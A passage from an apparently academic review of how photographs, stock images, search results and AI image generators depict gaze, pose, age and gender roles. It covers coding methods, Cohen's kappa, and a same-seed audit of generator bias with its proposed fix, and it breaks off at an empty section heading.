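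In an earlier article, *The Photograph as an Intersection of Gazes*, Lutz and Collins distinguished seven kinds of looking in and around a picture:

- the photographer's, through the viewfinder
- the magazine's, in choosing, cropping and captioning
- the reader's
- the non-Western subject's
- that of any Westerner in the frame
- the look that mirrors or cameras in the subjects' hands turn back on them
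- the researchers' own

Only some of these can be coded from the printed page. They sorted the subject's gaze into four categories: at the camera, at something in the frame, into the distance, or not visible. Someone looked at the camera in 24% of the 468 pictures they coded for this. In 14% of the whole sample, no gaze was visible because the figures were tiny, the scene was dark or something covered the face.

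Children and old people looked at the camera more often than other adults, poor people more often than the better-off, people with darker skin more often than those with lighter skin, and people in local dress more often than those in Western clothes. All these differences were statistically significant. Lutz and Collins concluded that facing the camera marked people as accessible to the reader, and that the magazine more often showed powerful people looking elsewhere.

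Lutz and Collins attributed the pattern to editors' choices. They rejected the idea that poorer people were simply less used to cameras, because rural people did not look at the camera more than city people, and the rate did not fall as cameras spread. Their explanation is plausible, since a photographer took about 11,000 pictures on an average assignment and the magazine printed 30 to 40. But a member of staff told them that children approach photographers more fearlessly and that men are often warier than women. Coding the unpublished pictures as well would have helped to separate what happened in the field from what the editors preferred.

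Lutz and Collins found by counting that Westerners largely disappeared from the photographs after 1969, but they needed interviews to learn why. Staff said the change was deliberate, because pictures of the author on location had come to look outdated. Lutz and Collins themselves thought the Vietnam War and decolonisation had also made Americans less comfortable with seeing themselves abroad.

They also interviewed 55 people in upstate New York and Hawaii about some of the photographs. These readers wanted to learn about other peoples but also to have their own middle-class American values confirmed. According to the summary in OpenStax's *Photography, Representation, and Memory*, the magazine made non-Western people look exotic, idealised and close to nature, and seldom showed traces of colonial history. That last finding depended on historical knowledge as well as the codebook.

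Lutz and Collins's most useful example for coding interaction is a 1960 photograph of two Western women and a central African man. The women stand at the upper left, smiling down at the man, who is at the lower right and looks at the ground in front of them. Lutz and Collins compared the people's heights, expressions and lines of sight, and noted that the gazes cross without meeting. A codebook could record each of these details separately, including in pictures of a doctor and a patient.

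### Where the camera stands

Gunther Kress and Theo van Leeuwen worked in visual semiotics, the study of how pictures carry meaning. In *Reading Images* (1996), they proposed that three features of a picture suggest a relation between the person in it and the person looking at it.

Gaze is the simplest feature to code. A person who looks at the camera seems to address the viewer and to want something, such as sympathy or attention, while the viewer can study someone who looks elsewhere without seeming to be noticed. Distance suggests how close the relationship is, as it does in person, so a close-up of a face suggests intimacy and a small, full-length figure suggests a stranger. Angle is both horizontal and vertical. A frontal view involves the viewer with the subject, and a side view suggests detachment. A camera looking down gives the viewer power over the subject, one at eye level suggests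 equality, and one looking up gives the subject power.

Lutz and Collins describe a photograph of a Venezuelan miner selling diamonds to a broker, taken inside the broker's shop and over the broker's shoulder. Readers therefore see the miner from the buyer's side, though some may still sympathise with the miner. In the hospital room, a camera behind the doctor would show the patient from above, and a camera beside the pillow would show the doctor leaning over the viewer. Counting the people, or even their roles, would give the same result for both hospital pictures.

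Pinto Coelho and Mota-Ribeiro (2014), who have applied this approach to advertisements, complain that researchers' preference for content analysis has left how such pictures work visually largely unexamined. The two methods can be combined, though, because camera height, the amount of the body in the frame and the direction of the face are all easy to code. Coding can't show whether viewers feel more powerful when they look down at someone, so researchers have to ask them.

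### Checking that coders agree

All these categories require judgment, so researchers usually have at least two people code the same pictures independently. For example, two coders might each look at 100 pictures of the hospital conversation and answer yes or no to "Does the doctor direct the nurse?"

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| **Coder A: no** | 7 | 45 | 52 |
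| **Total** | 47 | 53 | 100 |

They agree on 85 pictures, so their raw agreement is 0.85. But two people who answered at random would also agree on many of them. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction for this, now known as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder says yes. Both would say yes by chance in 0.48 × 0.47 = 0.2256 of the pictures, and both would say no in 0.52 × 0.53 = 0.2756. The sum, $p_e$, is about 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.70, which means the coders achieved about 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

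The correction matters most for rare categories, such as function ranking in the 1991 count. Suppose both coders say yes to 2 pictures, both say no to 90, and they disagree on the other 8, with each saying yes to 4 of them. Raw agreement rises to 0.92. But each coder has said yes only 6 times, so they would agree about 0.89 of the time by chance. Kappa falls to about 0.29, which means the coders do not reliably identify the same pictures as belonging to the category.

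Mager and Helgeson accepted 0.70 as their minimum, a common threshold for exploratory work, and used other measures that also correct for chance. They found relations harder to code than the number of people. Agreement was 0.98 on the number of women in an advertisement but 0.73 on function ranking, after repeated training sessions in which the researchers clarified the codebook. They stopped counting old people because the coders could not agree on who looked old. Counts of perceived age in generated pictures may be unreliable for the same reason.

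Researchers also have to decide what to do when coders disagree. For Goffman's categories, Mager and Helgeson kept only the advertisements where both coders agreed on whether the category was present. In the hospital example, that would remove 15 pictures, probably those where the doctor and the nurse seem to be deciding something together. The remaining pictures would make the hierarchy look clearer than it was. It would be better to have a third coder settle these cases or to report them as ambiguous.

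### What a code leaves out

High agreement shows that coders see the same thing, but they may all misunderstand it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that a wink and an involuntary twitch can look identical, an example the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. Two coders could agree that one eye is closed without either knowing whether the person is winking. For this reason, thick evaluation relies on people who know the setting to judge what a picture means.

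A woman peering over a man's shoulder seemed to Goffman to be hiding, while a man standing behind a woman usually looked like a protector. A coder who recorded only that one person stood behind the other would lose this difference.

Researchers could also code a look into the camera in the same photograph in the same way and draw opposite conclusions from it. Kuipers and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, treat eye contact with the camera as a typically male pose that shows a person as active and present. Lutz and Collins found it most often among people with the least power.

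A category's meaning can also change when researchers apply it to a new kind of picture. Goffman used "licensed withdrawal" to mean withdrawing from the situation the person was in. Döring's version for selfies codes people as withdrawn when they look away from the camera, which makes sense when the person is alone and holding the phone. In the hospital scene, though, this rule would code a nurse watching the patient as withdrawn and a nurse who ignores the patient to smile at the camera as engaged.

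Goffman drew the categories largely from American advertising of the 1970s, and they do not work equally well everywhere. Studies reviewed by Kuipers and colleagues found only limited support for them in Australia. In American magazines for Black readers, coders put half of the advertisements under "other". Several categories did not appear in Korean girls' magazines, where men often posed in ways that American researchers considered feminine. An audit that applied the categories unchanged to generated pictures of a Seoul hospital might record a stereotype where local viewers saw nothing unusual, or miss one that they recognised.

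Kuipers and colleagues adapted their own codebook for 5,840 images from Dutch and Italian fashion magazines. They replaced "feminine touch" with plain descriptions such as hand on face or hand holding another person, and had coders from several countries test every category. They also added categories based on a pilot sample, including an "empty gaze" directed at the camera without making eye contact. Between 1982 and 2011, the differences between men and women grew in the Italian magazines, while men in the Dutch ones increasingly adopted poses that earlier researchers had called feminine. If the researchers had recorded only "feminine pose", they could not have identified which gestures the men had adopted.

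## What have studies of stock photographs and image search found?

Goffman and the researchers who followed him could see the page each advertisement ran on and the product it sold. But stock photographers take pictures without knowing who will buy them or what the captions will be, and the same picture may go to a hospital, a bank and a newspaper. This affects how stock pictures show people together, and it also matters for image generators because developers train them on pictures from the web, where stock is common.

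### Pictures made to fit any caption

The media scholars Paul Frosh and David Machin described the stock photography trade in the early 2000s, Frosh in a book and Machin in a 2004 article on image banks, the large collections that agencies such as Getty license. Aiello and Woodhouse (2016) build on both in *When corporations come to define the visual politics of gender*. In their account, a stock picture usually portrays a general concept rather than a specific person or situation. The photographer takes an activity out of its usual setting, keeps the background plain and uses props to show what type of person each figure is.

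A stock photograph of a hospital room would need only a white coat, a stethoscope, a clipboard and a pale wall. A ward's name on a whiteboard or an expression that suits only bad news would put off most buyers. The relationship between the people is probably left vague for the same reason. Two smiling people looking at a tablet can illustrate a diagnosis, an insurance policy or a training day, as long as viewers can't tell who is explaining what. A coder recording which of them leads would often have to answer "unclear".

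By the 2010s the clichés had become a joke, especially the many pictures of women laughing alone with salad. In February 2014 Getty and Lean In, the women's foundation of the Facebook executive Sheryl Sandberg, announced a collection meant to change how stock pictures portray women (*The Lean In Collection*, 2018). According to *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015), the partners argued that existing pictures showed working women as sidelined, sexualised or in supporting roles, which is partly a complaint about role assignment. Marketing-Interactive reports that each picture is vetted for whether the woman in it has agency and whether she is speaking or doing something. A researcher who used the collection as a reference would be comparing a generator's images with a campaign's idea of how women at work should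 look.

Aiello and Woodhouse studied a related Getty project called Genderblend. A search for the keyword returned 374 pictures, compared with more than 7,000 in the Lean In collection, and many appeared in both. They did a close reading rather than a count, so "predominant" is their judgment when they apply it to a treatment. One of them had also interviewed 40 Getty photographers, six of whom had pictures in Genderblend.

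Researchers found that the Getty project treated two groups of people differently. Women working as engineers or soldiers, and fathers looking after babies, appeared with co-workers or children in cluttered workplaces and homes, handling tools or cradling infants. Transgender, androgynous and queer people mostly appeared in studio portraits or tight crops against muted backgrounds, which drew attention to tattoos, chest hair or wrinkles. A demographic count would not have shown this difference, because Getty included both groups.

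The pictures in the first group also looked like documentary photographs. Their backgrounds were in focus, and some had lens flares that Aiello and Woodhouse took to be deliberate. Some photographers had cast models or used their friends and children, while others had sought out real engineers, boat builders and scientists. A coder who took a sharp, busy background as a sign of documentary practice would misclassify these pictures, and nobody could tell from the pictures alone which people really did the jobs shown.

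### What people do together in stock pictures

Thurlow, Aiello and Portmann (2020), in *Visualizing teens and technology*, analysed how photographs from three major image banks show teenagers with digital devices, using the visual semiotics that Kress and van Leeuwen helped to found. The pictures consistently put the technology at the centre and the relationships at the edge. They also reflected assumptions about gender and class that the subject of teenagers using technology did not explain.

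Aiello, Thurlow and Portmann (2023) analysed 600 stock photographs of social media for *Desocializing Social Media*. They recorded each picture's content, composition and relation to the viewer. They also examined the pictures' keywords and two samples of stock photographs used in English-language news reports. The people shown were emotionally flat and largely asocial, although the pictures were about how people keep in touch.

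Some of this has an innocent explanation, because a still photograph of someone alone with a phone can't show the friends they may be talking to. That explanation is less convincing for pictures of several people in one room. In those pictures, a coder could record who holds the device, whether the others look at it or at one another, and whether anyone touches anyone else. Who holds the device matters because it often shows who is in charge of the task. The women in the Genderblend workplaces held screwdrivers, tablets and 3D printers, which is partly how Getty marked them as the ones doing the work.

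Both analyses cover pictures of people with technology, so they can't show that stock pictures of hospitals or classrooms are equally asocial. But both describe people who share a frame and interact little, as Frosh and Machin's account would lead one to expect.

### Who appears in image search

Many people who need a picture use a search engine instead of going to an agency, and the results mix stock photographs with pictures from other sources. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, found that the Google pictures they collected came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo websites.

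In July 2013, Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each of 96 job titles based on occupations in US labour statistics. They had three online workers label the people in each picture, and kept 45 jobs after filtering. For a job in which half the workers were women, their model predicted that about 45% of the pictures would show women. The pictures also tended to exaggerate the imbalance in jobs dominated by one sex, though the evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.06).

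Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, repeated the comparison with 2020 workforce figures and added race. They found little improvement since Kay's study. In a much larger study, Guilbeault and colleagues searched Google for 3,495 social categories, from "doctor" to "neighbour", and hired 6,392 people to classify the faces in the top 100 pictures for each as male or female. On their scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the 685 occupations that they could match to official statistics averaged 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the pictures. The last row shows these averages as percentages.

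| Study | Group | Share of the workforce | Share in the search pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | Women | 50% | About 45% |
| Metaxa and colleagues | Women | 50% | 42% |
| Metaxa and colleagues | People of colour | 22% | 16% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Women, average of 685 occupations | 46% | About 42.5% |

The gaps for women range from about three to eight percentage points, always in the same direction. This bias is modest, and smaller than many people would guess from the example pictures that circulate.

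The claim that search exaggerates stereotypes is less secure. Pew Research Center (2018) analysed over 10,000 search pictures for 105 occupations, using software to classify each person as male or female. According to the trade site HR Dive, 38% of the real occupations were at least 80% male or 80% female, but only 21% of the searches were dominated by one gender. So Pew found the pictures more mixed than the jobs, while Kay had found them slightly less mixed. Some of the difference may come from the software. If a program mislabels one face in ten, a job whose pictures are 85% male will appear 78% male and fall below the 80% line. Random errors push the totals towards an even split, so an audit that uses software to label faces should first measure the software's error rate.

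All of these studies count individuals, and two took extra steps to isolate them. Kay and colleagues dropped jobs whose images mostly showed workers with clients or patients, such as hairdressers, because they couldn't tell from the labels which person was the worker. They considered asking the labellers who had the job, but feared that the answers would reflect the labellers' own stereotypes. Guilbeault and colleagues used software to crop each image closely around a face, so that coders would not have to decide whom to look at. Both decisions were sensible for measuring who appears, but they removed scenes of people interacting, such as a hairdresser bending over a client or a nurse over a patient.

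Studies of framing are slightly more relevant here. *Representativeness and face-ism* covers four search engines (Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex) and measures how much of each picture the face takes up, since portraits of men tend to concentrate on the face and portraits of women tend to include more of the body. Of 24 comparisons of framing and the numbers of women and men, 13 were biased against women, four were biased against men and seven showed no significant difference. AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, found the same pattern outside stock photographs and image search, in 103,085 film posters in 11 languages, where women more often appeared full length and men as a face or upper body.

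Searches for occupations may also be unrepresentative of what people look for. Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions in Pixels*, collected 54,070 different image searches by 643 Americans. Fewer than 5% were open-ended searches for people, in which the engine could show anyone, and over 30% of those were about fashion. The occupation studies are still useful for auditing generators, because people often ask generators for a doctor or a boss, but the studies' numbers don't describe what an ordinary user of image search sees in a day.

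### The younger woman and the older man

Age affects how viewers interpret a scene with two people. If a hospital scene shows a grey-haired man and a 25-year-old woman, many viewers will assume he is the more senior of the two before they notice either person's coat.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men in every source, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. For celebrities, the researchers compared real ages instead of how old people looked, and women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb and 5.35 years younger in Google pictures. Men were more likely to look older than women in better-paid and more prestigious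 jobs, but the correlations were very weak (0.08 to 0.11).

These figures compare faces across a whole set of pictures, so they can't show whether older men and younger women appear together, which would make the age gap look like a difference in rank. To find out, a coder would have to compare the ages of people within each picture.

### How far pictures shift beliefs

Kay and colleagues asked people what share of workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image search results with an altered gender balance and asked again. The first answers were fairly accurate. The pictures accounted for about 7% of the second answer, so a page showing 90% women instead of 10% would raise someone's estimate by five or six percentage points.

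In the 2024 experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, 423 Americans searched Google for pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations, or for unrelated things such as apples. They then rated the gender they associated with each occupation, on the same scale from −1 to 1. Those who had searched for pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from neutral than either of the other groups. This average effect is small, but the effect was much larger for some occupations. People who had read about the job "model" rated it −0.32, while those who had searched for pictures of it rated it −0.62.

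The 2025 experiment asked 459 participants about the ages of workers in different occupations. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation guessed that its workers were 5.46 years younger on average than those who uploaded a picture of a man did. But participants chose their own pictures, so someone who already thought of librarians as young women may have chosen a picture to match. Comparing participants who searched for pictures with people who saw no pictures of occupations is fairer. The people who saw none guessed ages 2.15 years lower for jobs that they associated with women, and searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years.

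All of these effects come from a single session, but people see such pictures for years, and the effects might build up or fade over that time. None of the three experiments varied who was helping whom, so they can't establish whether always seeing women in the assisting role changes what people expect of them.

### From stock sites to generators

Evidence supports parts of the argument that generators learn their poses from stock photographs, but other parts are inference.

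Developers take many of their training pictures from the web, and stock sites supply some of the pictures a web search returns. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that bias in AI models that handle pictures "may stem in part" from training on public images, but they didn't test this. A developer could test whether stock pictures contribute by training the same generator twice, with and without the pictures from stock sites, and comparing the results for the same prompts and seeds. Counting the stock sites' web addresses in a training set would not be enough, because customers put the pictures they license on their own sites, where there may be nothing to identify them as stock.

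Developers' filters could raise the share of stock photographs in the training data, because professional studio pictures would probably pass quality checks like the Lens team's more often than snapshots of a real ward. The agencies' captions could also affect what a generator learns. Aiello and Woodhouse found several Getty pictures of a long-haired woman in classic feminine clothes whose titles called her a "transgender man". A generator trained on Getty's titles would learn this mistake. If its developer had rewritten the captions, as the Lens team did, it would learn only from another model's description of the picture.

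Resemblances between AI-generated pictures and stock photographs are easier to find. Senft Everson, Gaysynsky and colleagues (2025), in *What does an AI-generated “cancer survivor” look like?*, used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to make 160 pictures, half of cancer survivors and half of cancer patients. Two coders looked at each picture without knowing the prompt, and a third person settled disagreements. Of the survivors, 80% looked healthy and 69% happy, and 65% of the pictures had no identifiable background. Medical staff appeared in 2.5% of the survivor pictures and 10% of the patient pictures. The coders noticed that very few survivor pictures showed anyone besides the survivor, who was usually standing or sitting. The plain walls, calm smiles and props, which included a cancer ribbon in 35% of the pictures, could have come from a stock catalogue. But the researchers didn't compare the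 pictures with stock photographs, and the phrase "a cancer survivor" in a prompt specifies one person, which partly explains why the survivors were usually alone.

*AI, Stock Photography, and Image Banks* compares stock photographs with AI-generated pictures, using 600 images from Shutterstock, Getty, Lexica (which offers pictures made with Stable Diffusion) and the AI-generated part of Adobe Stock. The researchers used the same wording on each, such as "Photography of a smiling person in [location]". The traditional stock banks showed too many women, while the generated pictures came closer to an even balance. Both leaned heavily towards European-looking people. If generators simply copied stock, they should also have shown too many women. However, people choose which generated pictures to offer for sale, so the balance on Adobe Stock may be due to the sellers. Because the wording asks for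 one smiling person, the comparison doesn't measure how either kind of picture shows people interacting.

Generated pictures are also replacing stock images. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes many posts in social media searches for health topics that used generated pictures to illustrate an idea or a metaphor, often with the look and format of stock images. If developers train on those posts, later generators will learn the stock style from generated pictures.

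### A close match to the wrong pictures

Stock photographs are an attractive reference for an audit because they are plentiful, come with keywords, and are as polished as generated pictures, so differences in quality won't distract coders. They are the right reference for some purposes, such as when a hospital wants to replace the stock pictures in its leaflets with generated ones and should check whether the new pictures are worse.

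Stock photography is the wrong reference for testing whether a generator shows people as they actually behave. Suppose coders look at three sets of 100 hospital pictures and record whether the doctor is looking at the patient.

| Set of pictures | Doctor looks at the patient |
|---|---|
| Generated | 88 |
| Stock | 90 |
| Documentary, many wards | 55 |

In this invented example, the generator's figure is two points from the stock figure and 33 from the documentary one. The generator would pass an audit against stock photographs, but comparing it with the documentary ones would show that it leaves out doctors who are reading notes, typing or talking to the nurse, which is a good part of what happens on a ward. The documentary figure could be off too, since photographers also favor doctors who are looking at the patient, but correcting for that would probably widen the gap.

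How realistic a picture looks doesn't help to tell these cases apart. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort Midjourney pictures from photographs collected on the web, all chosen to be difficult. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A generator can therefore make pictures that people can barely tell from photographs, and stock photographs also look realistic without recording an actual consultation.

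Some stock photographs are better evidence than others. A Getty photograph of real engineers posed in their own workshop is fair evidence of their tools and clothes, but poor evidence of who normally holds the drawing and who asks the questions.

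## How do generators pose a man and a woman given the same job?

Unlike a stock library, an image generator lets the user decide who appears. If a hospital asks for a woman doctor for a recruitment poster, a demographic count of the results only reflects the prompt. It doesn't show whether the women are examining someone or standing with folded arms and smiling at the camera.

Counting the men and women in generated images is informative when the prompt leaves gender open. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared several versions of Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, and every model drew only men as construction workers. Counts are much less informative once the prompt steers who appears. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) added diversity instructions to prompts for five occupations. The number of women among ten chief executives rose from seven to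 ten with DALL·E 3 and from none to ten with Grok-2. The annotators labelled each person's gender and race and whether the person fitted the stereotype for the job, so a woman chief executive went against the stereotype whatever she was doing in the picture.

### Smiles and tilted heads

Studies of how generators pose people began with faces. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,300 pictures of people in 153 occupations, made by DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI generator. The women smiled and had their heads pitched down more often than the men, and the difference was greater than in Google Images.

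Their prompts named the occupation but not the gender, which makes the result harder to interpret. If a generator mostly draws florists as women and welders as men, and its florists smile more than its welders, the women will smile more overall even if men and women in the same job smile equally often. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) has the same problem. In 602 workplace pictures from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, 72.9% of the women and 29.5% of the men were smiling, but the difference may partly reflect which jobs the generators showed women doing.

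Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) avoided this in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* by asking for a portrait of "a man" or "a woman" without naming a job. They made 768 portraits on three commercial platforms in March and April 2025. They had planned to record only whether each person smiled, but DALL·E 3 made everyone smile and Midjourney almost nobody, so recording only yes or no would have shown no difference between men and women. They measured the curve of the lips instead and found that women's smiles were stronger. They also measured how far each head tilted sideways and how much of the picture the face filled.

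| Platform | Stronger smiles in women | More sideways tilt in women | Larger faces in men |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Yes | Yes, the largest difference | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Yes | Yes, but small | No |
| Midjourney 6.1 | Too few smiles to compare | No | Yes |

The differences were modest. Women's heads tilted by 7.7 degrees on average and men's by 5.6. The study doesn't confirm Sun and colleagues' finding about heads, because it measured sideways tilt and they measured downward pitch.

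The association between manner and gender also runs in the other direction, so a user who specifies only a manner may unknowingly affect the gender shown. When Weinmann and colleagues asked for "a person", 73% of the portraits showed women. When they asked for "a competent person", 23% did, and Stable Diffusion drew no women in 64 attempts. Asking for "a warm person" made no significant difference. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, found that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

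### One seed, one changed word

A fair comparison gives the man and the woman the same job and the same starting noise. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, used a similar method with captions from picture collections. They kept the starting noise fixed and changed only the gender word, including a version with a neutral word such as "person". Objects named in the caption appeared equally often for both genders, but the objects the generator added on its own differed. The neutral pictures resembled the men's more than the women's.

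Chakraborty and colleagues, who define depiction bias by comparing same-seed pairs, built an audit called POSE to find visual differences without choosing in advance which ones to look for. They used four downloadable generators: Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ. The prompts asked for a realistic photograph of a man or a woman "working as" one of 20 occupations, which ranged from electricians (2.9% women in the United States) to hairdressers (92.1%). Each generator made 50 pairs per occupation (4,000 in all) and 50 more from prompts that named no job.

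An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, then described every picture under eight headings: activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, clothing, grooming and objects. Its instructions were to write "the person" and never to mention or infer gender, age, competence or status. This keeps gendered words out of the descriptions. But the judge can still see whether the person looks like a woman, which could influence how it describes an ambiguous pose.

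The researchers grouped similar phrases into a fixed vocabulary of 533 to 599 concepts per generator, such as "holding a tool". They froze this list before comparing men with women, so the gaps couldn't influence which concepts they chose. Even if a generator depicted men and women alike, about 27 of 550 concepts would appear to differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers also applied a statistical correction for running many tests.

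Because a free description can leave out something plainly in the picture, the judge also went back to each picture and answered yes or no for every concept on the list. To check these answers, the researchers used an object detector to find tools and a pose estimator to find wrists, and counted an object as held if a wrist lay inside the box around it. The judge and the detectors agreed on 80.7% of the pictures, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.49, well below the 0.70 that Mager and Helgeson required of human coders. The check on head position went better, but the check on whether the person leaned over the work failed, partly because the hips were out of the frame in a third of the pictures.

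The researchers also had a different AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answer the same questions about 800 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The two judges agreed closely on whether the person looked at the camera (kappa 0.92) and less well on whether the person was performing a task (0.65). In both sets of answers, women were shown performing tasks less often than men, but the gap was 6 percentage points with Gemini and 19 with Claude. The direction of the gap is therefore more trustworthy than its size. No human coders labelled any pictures, so the study can't show which judge was more accurate.

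### What the job adds

If women doctors smile more than men doctors, the generator may simply draw smiling women everywhere. To separate the two possibilities, Chakraborty and colleagues used a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the gap found without a job from the gap found with one:

$$\text{DiD}_{p,k} = \Delta_{p,k} - \Delta_{\varnothing,k}$$

Here $\Delta_{p,k}$ is the share of women in occupation $p$ who show concept $k$ minus the share of men who do, and $\Delta_{\varnothing,k}$ is the same gap in the portraits with no job specified. The following numbers are invented.

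| Concept | Women, no job | Men, no job | Gap | Women doctors | Men doctors | Gap | What the job adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Performing a task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Bare shoulders | 0.60 | 0 | +0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

Most of the smiling gap exists even when the prompt doesn't mention medicine, and naming the job adds only 0.10. The gap in performing a task appears only when the prompt names the job. In the last row, the doctors' clothes remove the difference, so −0.60 means the gap disappeared, although it looks like the worst bias in the table. Readers therefore need the gap for doctors as well as the final column.

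The real pictures followed a similar pattern. Bare shoulders differed by about 0.6 in the plain portraits and not at all in work clothes. The gaps in activity and head position appeared only when the prompt named a job. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the role creates the gap in posture. For activity, this is partly true by design, since a person without a job has no task to perform. A better control would be an activity that isn't a job, such as reading a newspaper. If the man read while the woman held the paper and smiled at the camera, the cause would be broader than occupation.

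### Men at work, women in portraits

All four generators showed women less often performing a task or looking down at their work, and more often idle, posing or framed as in a portrait. Men more often had the tools of the job, such as the firefighter's hose, the janitor's mop and the judge's gavel. They also more often wore watches and glasses, which the prompts didn't mention. PixArt-Σ drew the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations.

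Sun and colleagues reported that a lowered head was more common among women in DALL-E 2's pictures, whereas the POSE audit found that looking down at the work was more common among men. The prompts and generators differed, so both results may be right. But a head bowed over an engine doesn't suggest deference, and an audit that measures only the angle of the head can't distinguish someone looking down at their work from someone being deferential.

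To compare occupations, Chakraborty and colleagues combined the concepts for activity, gaze, posture, framing and objects into one score per picture. A picture scores higher the more it resembles how the generator shows women in the other 19 occupations. On average, the woman's picture in a pair scored higher than the man's, with the gap ranging from 0.42 standard deviations for Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 0.83 for PixArt-Σ. The average gap was positive for every occupation in every generator, though the margin of error included zero in 18 of the 80 combinations. The gap tended to be wider in occupations that employ fewer women, and this pattern was statistically significant in three of the four generators.

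The generators differed in which occupations had the widest gaps. The rank correlation between any two generators across the 20 occupations was between 0.04 and 0.45, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because with 50 pairs, each occupation's score has a margin of error of nearly 0.3. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it, since scores went as high as 1.47, for veterinarians in PixArt-Σ. A publisher therefore can't rely on an audit of one generator when choosing another.

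Age differed even more consistently. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, and the average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years across generators. In three generators, the gap widened as the occupation's pay rose. Guilbeault and colleagues found a similar but much weaker link with pay in online pictures. PixArt-Σ showed no link with pay, but its female janitors looked 23.7 years younger than its male janitors. Software estimated these ages, and it could misjudge men and women differently, for example by adding years for a beard.

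### When the generator settles the pose

The images for the woman's prompt and the man's prompt start from identical noise, so they must diverge during the run. They should diverge early, since generators settle the broad arrangement first. According to *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023), a disturbance in the early steps also changes the result more than a later one.

Chakraborty and colleagues decoded the unfinished pictures to see when the man's layout and the woman's diverged. In three generators, the difference reached 80% of its final size within the first 11 or 12% of the steps, and in PixArt-Σ it took 25%. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) found similar timing in newer generators by tracking how well the unfinished picture matched the prompt. Improvement in the match slowed after about 14% of the run in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. Yu and Lu didn't compare men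 with women, so their result supports only the claim that generators settle the layout early.

Changing the gender word after that point often comes too late. Chakraborty and colleagues used one gender's prompt for the early steps and the other's for the rest. The finished pictures kept 57 to 81% of the first layout. The second gender appeared only half the time in FLUX.1-dev, but always in PixArt-Σ.

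The researchers propose a fix that needs no retraining. During the early steps, the generator calculates how it would change the picture for the man's prompt and for the woman's, and applies the average. After that, it follows only the prompt the user wrote. This adds about 20% more computation. Adding an instruction to the prompt takes less, but it removed only 14 to 18% of the gaps that came with the job.

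### A score of zero can hide a reversal

Chakraborty and colleagues compared their fix with Fair Diffusion, a method that *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* introduced to steer generators towards more balanced pictures. They adapted it to change pose instead of the balance of men and women. They gave it concepts from their own audit and had it push each gender away from the stereotyped ones.

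| | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev | PixArt-Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score gap, no fix | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gap after Fair Diffusion | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Gap after early averaging | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Job-related gaps left after Fair Diffusion | 129% | 71% | 105% | 88% |
| Job-related gaps left after early averaging | 38% | 28% | 42% | 40% |

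On Stable Diffusion 2.0, Fair Diffusion has the best combined score in the table, 0.02, but it made the job-related gaps larger. The two results differ because the combined score keeps plus and minus signs, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, while the job-related total adds up the size of each gap regardless of direction.

Suppose that male janitors lead by 0.30 on mopping and by 0.30 on looking at the floor, for a total of 0.60. After a fix, women lead by 0.30 on mopping, while men still lead by 0.30 on looking at the floor. The signed differences now add up to 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, so the bias seems to have gone, but their absolute values still add up to 0.60. Something similar happened in Fair Diffusion's pictures, where the woman got the mop and the man was left standing. In its pictures of pilots, the woman got the clipboard while the man posed.

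A hospital using such a tool could get a perfect score by replacing pictures of idle women with pictures of idle men. An audit should therefore add up the absolute values of the gaps, and also report the signed figure to show the direction of the remaining gaps.

### What early averaging leaves

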